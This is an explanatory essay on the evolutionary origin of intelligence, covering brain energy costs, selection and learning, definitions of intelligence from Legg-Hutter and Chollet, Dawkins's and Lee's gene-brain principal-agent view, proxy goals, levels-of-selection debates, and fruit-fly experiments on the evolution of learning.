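# The origin of intelligence: how selection and learning produced minds, and whether machine intelligence follows the same route

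## What an account of the origin of intelligence must explain

An account of the origin of intelligence must explain how living things came to solve problems by perceiving, remembering, learning and reasoning, and how one lineage of apes came to solve so many kinds of problem. Biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have worked on these questions since Darwin. Computer scientists joined them in the twentieth century because, if a natural process produced minds, engineers might be able to repeat or shorten it. General intelligence means the ability to solve many kinds of problem, including new ones, rather than a specialised skill such as bat echolocation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

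### What a brain costs

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, or 2% of a 70 kg body. *Synapses*, a review of energy use in the brain, reports that the brain consumes about 49 ml of oxygen a minute, close to 20% of the 250 ml that the whole body consumes at rest. Skeletal muscle consumes the same share but makes up 40% of the body. *The restless brain* reports that mental tasks often raise the brain's energy use by less than 5%, so an animal's brain uses almost as much energy when the animal is awake and idle as when it is thinking hard.

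Other mammals' brains use a smaller share of the body's energy. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* puts the share at 8% in mice, 13% in monkeys and 20–25% in humans, although the brain is 2–3% of body mass in all three. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts it at 9–13% in chimpanzees. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives 3–4% for most mammals and about 8% for monkeys and apes. These estimates are not fully consistent, but humans have the highest share in all of them. The subplate paper also puts the brain's share of resting energy at roughly 87% in a human newborn and 44% in a five-year-old, and parents have to provide most of that energy.

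Most organisms have no brain, and a lineage can survive without much intelligence. Biologists dispute whether intelligence even helps. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives the examples of cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis and have existed for some 2.7 to 3.5 billion years, and horseshoe crabs, which have kept much the same form for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Bacteria also contain more carbon than all animals together. Selection should remove an organ that uses as many resources as the brain unless it leads to more descendants, so an account of the origin of intelligence must explain how intelligence does so.

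### Selection and learning

Natural selection is change in a population when heritable differences affect how many descendants individuals leave. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness, where fitness is expected success in leaving descendants).
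3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability of fitness).

Natural selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria with different division times, growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose that one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. If they start in equal numbers, the faster strain outnumbers the slower by about 1,000 to 1 after ten hours, though no cell has taken food from another. Natural selection does not require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with a copying enzyme and raw material in a test tube. Ordinary RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary RNA every 4.1, so the mutant came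 to dominate. Any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences may evolve, whether the inheritance is genetic or cultural.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary of the process perhaps the most commonly cited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists several exceptions to it. For example, a population at equilibrium can meet the conditions without changing. The philosopher Samir Okasha found a subtler exception. Long-legged wolves may have more cubs on average, and cubs may on average resemble their parents, but if the wolves with the most cubs are the ones whose cubs do not resemble them, legs will not get longer. He therefore requires that parents with more offspring also have offspring with more of the trait. These refinements matter more for the philosophy of biology than for the history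 of brains, where Lewontin's version is adequate. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that this version is best read as a conditional statement that a population will change if it meets the conditions. The conditions do not determine the direction of change or give any reason to expect minds to evolve.

Learning is a lasting change in what an individual does, or can do, that results from its own experience. A rat that finds food at the end of one arm of a maze goes there sooner the next day, though its genes have not changed. Learning is a fast inner loop of adaptation within one lifetime, and selection is a slow outer loop over generations. Learning depends on nerve cells, appetites, and rules by which connections between cells strengthen or weaken, all of which selection produced. What animals learn also affects which of them leave descendants, but what an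 animal has learned is lost when it dies unless another animal has copied it.

The two loops also differ in what they can store. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) describes evolution as a channel of very low bandwidth into the genome. He argues that it can carry only information that bears on selection and concerns stable features of the environment. An animal has to learn short-lived facts, such as where fruit is ripe this week, through the inner loop.

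### Terms from machine learning

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The design is loosely based on nerve cells and the connections between them. What the network does depends on its weights, and large networks have many billions of them.

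Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. The programmer chooses a loss, *L*, a number that is high when the network's output is bad. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the step size, and the loss falls over many repetitions. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Variants arise regardless of whether they would be improvements, and some leave more descendants than others.

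In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a numerical reward after each action, but is not told the right answer. It finds out by trial which actions bring more reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a minimal program of this kind, which keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation. Otherwise it acts at random, so that it keeps gathering evidence about the alternatives.

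Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Later stages, often using reinforcement learning, turn the predictor into an assistant. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining is more like the outer loop, the inner loop or neither.

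### Three definitions of intelligence

Psychologists began by studying how people differ. Alfred Binet's 1905 test had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. Charles Spearman had reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Psychologists extract *g* by factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores with a few underlying variables, so it describes a pattern across many people and many tests. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Running, swimming and jumping tests would also yield a general factor, but that wouldn't show that the human body can cope with the surface of Venus. Similarly, *g* shows that human mental abilities are correlated, but not how wide a range of problems humans can solve.

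Legg and Hutter wanted a measure for any system at all, including ones with no human population to compare them with. From some 70 earlier definitions they distilled one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The idea has its roots in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises reward in an unknown world, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts. In mathematical form the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

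Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each further bit halves the weight: an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily so that the measure rewards agents who prefer simple explanations. The price is that no procedure can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the scale runs from the simplest reactive agents to optimal ones, but notes that nobody can apply it directly to a real agent.

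Chollet argues that performance at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill at a known task by building in the solution or supplying unlimited training data, and the resulting system may still fail at the next task. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends with more skill. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale, because he holds that a measure only makes sense for a stated range of tasks. For now, he argues, the human range is the only one researchers can assess.

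To put his definition into practice, Chollet built a set of abstract visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle, while performance definitions may be so loose that existing systems pass. The first objection applies more to the test than to his definition, since skill acquisition could be tested in other ways.

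Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rates poorly on both views. Legg and Hutter rank it below their agent that keeps a small table of rewards, because Deep Blue can do nothing outside chess. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who built it. The same skill in a person would be good evidence of intelligence, because a person has to acquire it.

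The definitions give more sharply different results for a bacterium. *Escherichia coli* compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago, keeps swimming if it has risen, and otherwise tumbles into a new direction. Legg and Hutter's measure would give this rule a low but positive score, because the rule brings reward in many simple environments. On Chollet's definition the score is close to zero, because the cell acquires hardly any new skill in its lifetime and the skill it has came from selection among its ancestors. The psychometric approach yields no score, because there is no set of tests on which individual bacteria differ. Legg and Hutter also remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by number of offspring. The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee, however, does include self-replication in his definition.

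The starting point of the history therefore depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence means achieving goals, the history begins with single cells, but if it means acquiring skills, it begins with organisms that learn. The general factor is a pattern in how members of a species differ, so a theory of why some people score higher than others need not explain why people can reason at all.

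### A short chronology

The dates for life, the Cambrian animals and *Homo sapiens* are those that Klotz takes from the palaeontological literature. The others are conventional estimates.

| Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.7–4.0 billion years ago | Origin of life |
| 600 million years ago, perhaps earlier | First nervous systems |
| 540 million years ago | Rapid diversification of animal body plans in the Cambrian |
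| 320 million years ago | Split between the lineages that led to birds and to mammals |
| 7 million years ago | First hominins, after the split from the chimpanzee lineage |
| 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* |

The date for nervous systems is the least secure, because soft tissue rarely fossilises and biologists have to infer much of the history from living animals. Even so, life existed for about three billion years before nerve cells appeared, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for less than a ten-thousandth of life's history. Crows and apes are both capable problem-solvers, and their lineages split more than 300 million years ago.

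### Where the accounts part

Researchers who agree on these dates still disagree about what produced intelligence. Selection may have shaped particular abilities directly, as it shaped the bacterium's rule for finding sugar. It may instead have produced animals that learn well, which then acquired particular abilities through experience. Humans may also owe much of their intelligence to techniques that people improved and passed down over generations.

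A second disagreement is about what offset the demands a larger brain placed on the body. Possible explanations include better food, an advantage over rivals, success with mates, and lower demands elsewhere in the body. Selection has no foresight, so the benefits had to offset the demands at every stage, and the later benefits of agriculture or mathematics cannot explain why the brains of remote ancestors grew.

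People have long argued about how much of the mind is inherited and how much is learned. One tradition treats the mind as a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolved, and another treats it as a blank slate. Chollet thinks both are probably wrong, and that people learn most of what they know but learn it quickly because they start with expectations about objects, agents, number and space. For engineers, the answer affects how much a machine would need built in and how much it could learn from data.

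An account must also address how likely human intelligence was to evolve. Only one species on earth has built a technological civilisation, and only a species intelligent enough to ask about the odds could observe that it had evolved. Human existence is therefore little evidence of how likely this was. Evidence that separate lineages reached similar abilities would be more informative, but only about the steps those lineages took independently. Everything before their last common ancestor, including the evolution of the nerve cell, might still have been a rare accident.

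## Brains as agents of genes

One explanation for why animals keep an organ that uses so much energy is that a brain can respond to events far faster than genes can. Richard Dawkins gave this explanation in the fourth chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which popularized the gene's-eye view, an approach that explains a trait by how it affects the copying of the genes that build it. Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who first studied economics, extended the idea in *Birth of Intelligence* (2020), comparing genes to an employer and the brain to an employee.

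### Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins distinguishes replicators, which pass on their structure largely intact when copied, from vehicles, which house replicators and deal with the environment. Genes are replicators and organisms are vehicles, and how well an organism does determines how many copies of its genes follow. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), writes that a replicator becomes common if it copies accurately, copies often and lasts. Bodies don't copy accurately, because a child inherits half of each parent's genes in a new combination, and by the fifth generation the share is down to one thirty-second. A single gene, however, can pass through thousands of bodies almost unchanged. Dawkins therefore calls bodies "survival machines", which exist because earlier bodies like them got their genes copied.

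"Selfish" describes only the effects of genes, which have no wishes or foresight. Saying that they "build" a brain "in order to" do something means that the genes that happened to produce such brains left more copies. Lee uses the same shorthand, and in the podcast interview *BI 080 Daeyeol Lee* (Brain Inspired, 2020) he defends it as a way to save words, provided the speaker remembers that evolution is blind.

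### From fixed responses to simulation

Genes affect a body by directing the making of proteins. A cell takes minutes or hours to respond this way, and an embryo takes weeks or months to develop, but a gazelle that hears a lion has less than a second to react. Genes can therefore influence the gazelle's next move only through the nervous system they helped build beforehand.

Dawkins compares the way genes control behaviour through brains to writing a chess program. The programmer supplies the rules, some ways to judge a position and some general advice, such as not to leave the king exposed, and then the program plays without his help. He cannot store the right moves for every possible game because there are more possible games than atoms in the galaxy. The comparison fits the timing, since genes also exert their influence in advance, but not the design, since natural selection works without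 a programmer's understanding of the task.

The simplest thing genes can supply is a fixed response. Dawkins gives a bodily example, a polar bear's thick white coat, which amounts to a forecast that the cub will be born into cold and snow. Behaviour can work in the same way, even without nerve cells. In a 2023 talk reported by the Johns Hopkins News-Letter, Lee gave the examples of *Lacrymaria*, a single-celled hunter, and the Venus flytrap, which counts the electrical impulses an insect sets off and closes on it accordingly. Fixed responses do well as long as the conditions that selected them recur. If the Arctic thawed quickly, white bears would be conspicuous, and selection would need many generations to change their colour.

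An animal that learns needs fewer detailed instructions from its genes. Dawkins imagines genes supplying one list of rewarding things (a sweet taste, orgasm, a mild temperature, a smiling child) and one of unpleasant things (pain, nausea, an empty stomach, a screaming child). The only other instruction is to repeat whatever led to things on the first list and avoid whatever led to things on the second. Such an animal can learn to eat a fruit that none of its ancestors encountered.

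Learning by trial and error takes time and energy, and an error may kill the animal. Dawkins's last step is therefore simulation. An animal with an internal model of its surroundings can work out, without falling, that a branch will not hold its weight. He speculates that consciousness might have arisen when the brain's model of the world became so complete that it had to include a model of the brain's owner. In his phrase, genes are the policy-makers and brains the executives, and as brains improved they took over more of the policy. The trend would end with genes giving the brain a single instruction, to do whatever seems best for keeping them in existence. Dawkins thought that no species had reached that point.

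Learning and simulation both need signals that something has gone wrong, and Lee, drawing on the study of decisions, thinks that different unpleasant feelings serve as signals for different methods. Physical pain is the oldest of these signals. As a child, Lee envied a friend's aunt who could pick up a hot pot without flinching, and only later understood that a person who feels no pain has little to keep her from injury. Disappointment occurs when an outcome is worse than expected, and an animal can register that without any model of the world. Regret occurs when another choice would have turned out better, and it requires the animal to simulate what it did not do. A person who wins £50 on one horse can feel regret without disappointment after seeing that another would have paid £500.

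### Lee's principal and agent

In economics a principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent is the person who carries it out. Suppose that a manufacturer sends a salesperson to a distant town. The salesperson learns which customers are keen and how hard she is working, and the manufacturer learns neither. He can only pay her according to something he can measure. Write *a* for her action, *m* for the measured result, *w*(*m*) for the pay it earns and *c*(*a*) for what the action costs her in effort. She will choose the action that gives the highest value of

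E[*w*(*m*)] − *c*(*a*)

where E means the expected value. The manufacturer cares about something else, his profit *v*(*a*) after paying her. The principal-agent problem is to choose *w* so that the action that is best for her is also good for him. If he pays commission on sales, she may sell a great deal at ruinous discounts, because *m* has risen and *v* has not.

Lee argues that genes and brains stand in this relationship:

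| Part of the problem | Manufacturer and salesperson | Genes and brain |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated task | Selling in a distant town | Choosing actions from moment to moment |
| What counts as success for the principal | Profit | Copies in later generations |
| Information that only the agent has | Which customers are keen today | What the senses detect now, and what the animal has learned |
| Terms fixed in advance | Commission on sales | Circuits that make some outcomes rewarding and others painful |
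| How the two come apart | Sales at a loss | Rewards that add nothing to fitness |

Lee lists five assumptions of the economic theory and checks each against biology because, as he told the Brain Inspired podcast, "analogy is not science". Three matter most. The first is that what the agent does must affect the principal, and an animal's behavior affects whether its genes get copied. The second is that the agent must know more than the principal. A brain knows more than its genes, which cannot perceive the world and would respond too slowly if they could. The third is that the principal must set the terms, which the agent can only accept or refuse. Lee compares this to the way genes largely specify how a brain develops.

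Lee argues that delegation is older than brains. Many biologists think that the first living things relied on RNA, which can both store information and speed up chemical reactions, but does neither especially well. DNA stores information better because it is more stable, and proteins can drive more kinds of reaction because they take more varied shapes. Lee treats the appearance of DNA and proteins as a division of labour that made copying more efficient, and the brain as a later case. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020) also reports his view that learning emerged as a solution to the conflict of interests between brain and genes. Genes that specify which outcomes are rewarding, and leave the brain to find actions that produce them, get much of the benefit of the brain's better information.

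The fit is weaker in two places. A salesperson can turn the job down, but a brain has no equivalent option. More importantly, she arrives with wants of her own that the manufacturer has to work around, whereas a brain's basic wants come from the genes. If selection could shape those wants freely, there would be no conflict to manage. The conflict arises because reward has to depend on something an animal can notice within seconds or hours. No sense organ registers the number of one's grandchildren, and by the time the number is known it is too late to learn from it. The economic theory that fits best is therefore the theory of pay when the employer can measure only a stand-in for what he cares about.

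### When reward and fitness come apart

A goal of this kind is a proxy goal, which an agent pursues because it once went along with what the agent was selected for. Sweetness is the usual example. For most of human history people were hunter-gatherers, food was often scarce and a sweet taste meant ripe fruit or honey. Suppose that unripe fruit scores 3 for sweetness and ripe fruit scores 8, and that ripe fruit also does more for survival. The two foods then rank in the same order for reward and for fitness, and an animal that seeks only sweetness eats much as it would if it were seeking descendants. A drink flavoured with saccharin might score 10 but supply no energy, so it would rank first for reward and last for fitness. The taste receptors and reward circuits still work as before, but sweetness no longer indicates food value. Dawkins mentioned saccharin, along with the dangers of real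 sugar where it is plentiful.

Sex with contraception has the same structure. A Prospect review of Stanovich's book describes it as pursuing a pleasure that evolved because it led to procreation, while preventing procreation. Lee does not think the brain breaks its contract with the genes by doing this. He argues that genes would do badly if they set rules for individual acts, because the same act can help in one situation and harm in another. The contract therefore covers outcomes, such as good food or a good mate, and contraception is compatible with all of them.

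Selection eventually reacts. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021) quotes Lee as writing that evolution would eliminate brains whose chosen behaviour prevented their genes from replicating. If a direct wish for children is partly heritable, people who have it should become more common wherever contraception is easy to get. But chemists discovered saccharin in 1879 and the contraceptive pill came on sale in 1960, so selection has had only a few generations to act. A proxy goal can therefore mislead animals long after the environment has changed. It can also mislead them in an otherwise unchanged environment if they find a substance that acts directly on the reward circuits, as addictive drugs do.

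### The length of the leash

The less an animal's genes specify its behaviour, the further it can stray from their interests. Stanovich describes this as the length of a leash, adapting an image from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who had written that genes hold culture on a leash. In a review of Stanovich's book, the psychologist Susan Blackmore explains that a bacterium is on a short leash, since its genes may specify exactly what the cell does in given circumstances, while long-lived and complex animals are on a longer one. The difference is like that between driving a car and sending a robot to Mars, where a radio signal takes from about three to 22 minutes to arrive. Engineers would see a rock too late to steer the robot around it, so they give it general goals and let it choose its route. Lee makes the same point with the Mars rover, and adds that there would be no point in fitting it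 with a clever computer and then steering it by joystick.

Stanovich thinks that humans have both kinds of control. The first, which he calls the autonomous set of systems, is a collection of processes that run automatically when triggered. It includes hunger, fear and face recognition, but also well-practised skills, so not everything automatic is inherited. The second is a slower analytic system. Its defining ability is to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one while working out what would follow, as he says in Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview given some 20 years after the book. This is Dawkins's simulation, but people can also apply it to their own goals, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it.

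On this basis, Stanovich distinguishes behaviour that serves the genes from behaviour that serves the person's own goals, which he calls instrumental rationality. The same behaviour usually serves both, because people must survive to pass on their genes. Where the two conflict, he favours the person's goals. He takes the phrase "robot's rebellion" from Dawkins's remark that humans alone can rebel against their replicators. Resisting a chocolate bar for the sake of one's health at 70 is a small example of such rebellion.

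Stanovich accuses some evolutionary psychologists of overlooking the difference. When people make mistakes in laboratory tests of reasoning, these researchers often reply that the response was a good strategy in the environment where humans evolved. Stanovich thinks this shows at most that the strategy was good for the genes. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, defend the approach he attacks. They accept that the methods of mathematicians and economists are useful for new problems such as producing scientific knowledge, but see no reason to make them the standard for human rationality in general. The two sides could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether to judge a mind by what it was selected to do or by what its owner is trying to do. Someone choosing a pension needs the second standard, although a biologist explaining why that person finds the choice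 difficult needs the first.

Stanovich has since conceded part of a related criticism. He told Beautiful Minds that the great majority of automatic responses are rational, and that experiments had concentrated on the exceptions. Overriding automatic responses matters most in what he calls hostile environments, where the usual cues mislead or other people arrange them for their own gain.

Siding with the person also needs an argument. Blackmore accepts Stanovich's analysis but asks why anyone who has given up belief in an inner self should favour the vehicle, when they could as rationally favour the ecosystem, human genes or great works of science. Another review, Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion*, points out that a drug addict's own goals may be bad for the addict. Stanovich answers that people have no neutral standpoint from which to assess their goals, and can only revise some in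 light of others until they conflict less. This reasonably describes how people change their minds, and it would help an addict who wants to stop, but it provides no argument against the goals of an addict who is content.

### Causes and bookkeeping

All these accounts explain behaviour by its effects on genes, and critics have disputed whether that is legitimate since Dawkins's book appeared. The philosopher Mary Midgley (1979) objected that classing genes as "replicators" went beyond the facts into metaphysics. Dawkins replied two years later that he had defined selfishness by its effects and had attributed no motives to molecules. That answers the complaint about motives, but not the harder objection that counting genes may only record the result of selection. Selection acts on whole animals, which live or die with all their genes together.

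The sickle-cell gene shows why the question is difficult. Where malaria is common, people with one copy have some protection from it. People with two copies have severe anaemia, and people with none lack the protection. Suppose their relative fitnesses are 1, 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. When the sickle-cell version makes up 1% of the copies in the population, nearly every copy is paired with the ordinary version. Its average fitness is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992, compared with 0.901 for the ordinary version, so it spreads. At 30%, it is paired with itself more often, so its average fitness falls to 0.76, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary version, and it declines. Its share settles at about 11%.

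These averages predict the change correctly. Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin argued in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) that the averages do not explain it, because the pair of genes helps or harms a person, and the gene's average is calculated from what happens to the pairs. Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) that a gene's partner is part of its environment. Most causes have effects that depend on circumstances. For example, a match is still a cause of fire even though it will not light under water.

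Samir Okasha, in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), distinguishes the gene's-eye view from selection between genes in the same body, which this debate tends to confuse. The gene's-eye view is a perspective biologists can adopt on almost any evolutionary change that alters gene frequencies. Selection between genes in the same body is a particular process, and it is much rarer. For example, a male mouse with one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype passes it to around 90% of his offspring, whereas he would pass on an ordinary gene to half. Males with two copies die or are sterile. No benefit to the mouse explains why the t haplotype persists, so here the gene-level explanation identifies a cause. Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), also accepts such cases, but he is wary of describing the rest of evolution as a contest between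 agents with agendas, because people find stories about schemers persuasive whether or not they are accurate.

The gene's-eye account of the brain is mostly a perspective under Okasha's distinction, because a brain depends on thousands of genes that all benefit when the animal survives and breeds. The argument about delegation can be restated in terms of animals, without treating genes as agents. In conditions that changed too fast for fixed responses, animals whose nervous systems learned and anticipated left more descendants, and the rewards that guided them were whatever had been correlated with reproduction. This version keeps the time lag, the built-in rewards and the proxy goals, and drops only the idea of genes as an employer. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, commenting on Dawkins's *A Survival Machine* (1996), complained of having to argue with people who thought that selfish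 genes explained more than they do. Readers who take the contract in Lee's model literally could make the same mistake.

The genes that build a brain may also favor different desires. Some genes are active only when they come from the father, and others only when they come from the mother. The biologist David Haig has argued that the father's genes benefit more when a child takes more from its mother, because her other children may have a different father. As his theory predicts, infants who lack working paternal copies of certain genes on chromosome 15 suck weakly. They later overeat, however, which the theory has to explain separately.

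Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who defend selection at several levels, make a broader objection in *Unto Others* (1998). They argue that groups, like individuals, can be vehicles, so a trait may spread because groups with more of it do better, even though it puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group. An experiment by the poultry scientist William Muir, published in 1996, shows that this can happen under artificial selection. He kept hens in shared cages and bred from the most productive cages rather than the most productive individual hens. Within a few generations, yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9%, because breeding from whole cages had selected against hens that pecked their neighbours to death.

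Gene selectionists reply that the genes for peaceful behaviour still spread because of their effects, and that Dawkins's scheme always allowed for vehicles larger than a body. Many theorists now regard the two descriptions as different ways to divide up the same total change, but they still dispute which is more informative and how often group differences have mattered in nature. The dispute affects which rewards we should expect minds to have evolved. Individual advantage easily explains pleasure in food. If competition between groups was strong, people might also have evolved to find fairness or loyalty rewarding even when it brought the individual no return.

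### What counts as intelligent

Lee defines intelligence as the ability of living things to solve complex problems, in a variety of environments, for their own self-replication. He adds the last condition because the usual definitions do not specify who has the problem or who decides that it is solved, and a solution for one party may be a disaster for another. The News-Letter reports his example of a parasitic worm, *Leucochloridium paradoxum*, which makes infected snails climb into bright, exposed places. Birds then eat the snails, and the worm reproduces inside the birds. The climbing looks stupid as snail behaviour, but it helps the worm replicate, so Lee credits the intelligence to the worm. By the same reasoning, he denies that present machines have intelligence of their own.

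Lee's definition is open to the objection that it makes every surviving organism intelligent by stipulation. He accepts that conclusion, and told Brain Inspired that bacteria are "of course" intelligent, only less so than people, just as they have weight but less of it. A definition that includes everything alive can still be useful if it gives reasons for ranking some living things above others, and Lee's ranks them by the complexity of the problems they solve and the range of environments they solve them in. Replication alone would not produce his ranking, because cyanobacteria have copied themselves for billions of years by solving a fairly narrow set of problems, while people have solved far more problems in far less time. Humans rank higher because of complexity and range, criteria that Legg and Hutter's definition, or Chollet's, could supply without any reference to life.

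In Lee's definition, replication determines what counts as success. He told Johns Hopkins Medicine that true intelligence should promote the replication of the genes responsible for it, and not interfere with it. The awkward consequence is that a mathematician who decides not to have children so that she has more time for proofs would be using her intelligence badly, however good the proofs. Lee could reply, as he does about decisions in general, that one bad outcome does not make a bad decision, and that brains with this much freedom have done well for their genes on average. That reply applies to the brain as a product of selection, but not to her choice, which was deliberate and which she would make again.

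## When learning pays, and how it guides evolution

An instinct can work the first time, whereas learning takes practice, risks errors and needs extra nerve tissue. Animals that learn should therefore do better only where the benefits of learning outweigh these drawbacks, and biologists have tried to identify those conditions.

### Change and regularity

The broadest answer is the environmental complexity thesis, which Godfrey-Smith set out in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). He argues that the function of cognition is to enable an organism to deal with environmental complexity, meaning variety that makes a difference to the organism. The stones on a river bed, for example, may come in many colours without making the river more complex for a bacterium. Godfrey-Smith traces the idea to Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, who both understood mental life as a way of coping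 with changing surroundings.

The thesis is about what cognition is for. It does not predict that every organism in a varied environment will evolve cognition. A tortoise's shell protects it from several kinds of predator without the tortoise having to tell them apart. A flexible response also needs a cue, and if no cue reliably indicates the state of the environment, an organism may do better to respond the same way every time. So the thesis needs a further account of which kinds of variety favour learning in particular.

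In 1991, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated change between generations from change within a lifetime. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. Biologists had often remarked that learning suits a changing world and instinct a constant one. Stephens drew his distinction because past experience is useless in a world that changes completely from moment to moment.

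A small example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an animal eats 20 meals in its life, each of red or blue berries. A meal of one colour provides 1 unit of food and a meal of the other provides none. An animal with an instinct for red always eats red. A learner tries each colour twice, then eats only the colour that fed it. Its larger brain uses 2 units over its life.

| Which berries are nourishing | Instinct for red | Learner |
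|---|---|---|
| Red, in every generation | 20 | 16 |
| Red or blue with equal chance, fixed for each lifetime | 10 on average | 16 |
| Red or blue with equal chance, drawn afresh at each meal | 10 on average | 8 on average |

The learner does better only in the second case. In the first, it loses two meals and feeds a larger brain to learn what the other animal inherits. In the third, it has nothing to learn. If red is nourishing in a share *p* of lifetimes, an animal with the instinct gets 20*p* units on average, which is less than the learner's 16 whenever *p* is below 0.8. A longer life raises that threshold. A learner that eats 200 meals still wastes only two of them on the wrong colour. If its brain again uses a tenth of the total, it keeps 178 units and does better whenever *p* is below 0.89.

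These averages apply to a species whose young scatter to places with different conditions. If a whole generation faces the same conditions, the red-eaters all starve in the first blue generation, despite their average of 10. Change over time can therefore favour learners more strongly than the table suggests. Even in an unchanging world, an animal may have to learn if it meets too many situations for its genes to supply a response to each, as in Dawkins's comparison with chess.

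### Selecting flies for learning

Testing such a theory requires animals that breed fast enough to evolve in a laboratory. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, observed that psychologists and molecular biologists had discovered a great deal about how learning works, but biologists had few hard facts about how it evolves. According to Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, their experiment with fruit flies varied how reliable a fly's experience was as a guide to the best action, and how fixed the best action was, across 30 generations.

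Let *R* be the chance that experience points to the right choice, and *F* the chance that one inherited choice is right. If *R* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.6, a fly that follows its experience chooses correctly 90% of the time, and a fly with an inborn preference 60%. If the values are swapped, the fly with the inborn preference does better, even though the environment still varies. If learning itself lowers fitness, *R* has to exceed *F* by enough to make up for it. The flies evolved much as this reasoning suggests, with the combination of *R* and *F* determining whether learning or an unlearned response evolved. The claim that learning evolves in variable environments is therefore too loose to be a prediction, because it leaves out whether experience is a reliable guide.

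Reliability also affects which things an animal learns easily. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats readily learned to avoid a taste that came before illness, but not a light and noise that came before illness. When the rats received electric shocks instead, they learned to avoid the light and noise but not the taste. Psychologists call this prepared learning, and the natural explanation is that among the rats' ancestors food had been a better sign of coming illness than lights or sounds. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, showed that selection can produce such a bias. They kept some populations of flies where odours were reliable and others where colours were. After 40 generations, the flies in each group learned better about whichever of the two had been reliable for their ancestors.

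Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, then at the University of Fribourg, bred flies for learning ability and looked for any disadvantages that came with it. They kept eight populations under selection and eight as controls, each with 150 adults per generation. The flies chose between orange and pineapple jelly as a place to lay eggs, and one of the two contained bitter quinine. Several hours later they got the same choice without the quinine. Flies that still avoided the flavour that had been bitter contributed more offspring to the next generation. Within 20 generations, the selected populations were markedly better than the controls at avoiding that flavour. They had evolved faster learning and better memory, but showed no detectable improvement in telling the flavours apart.

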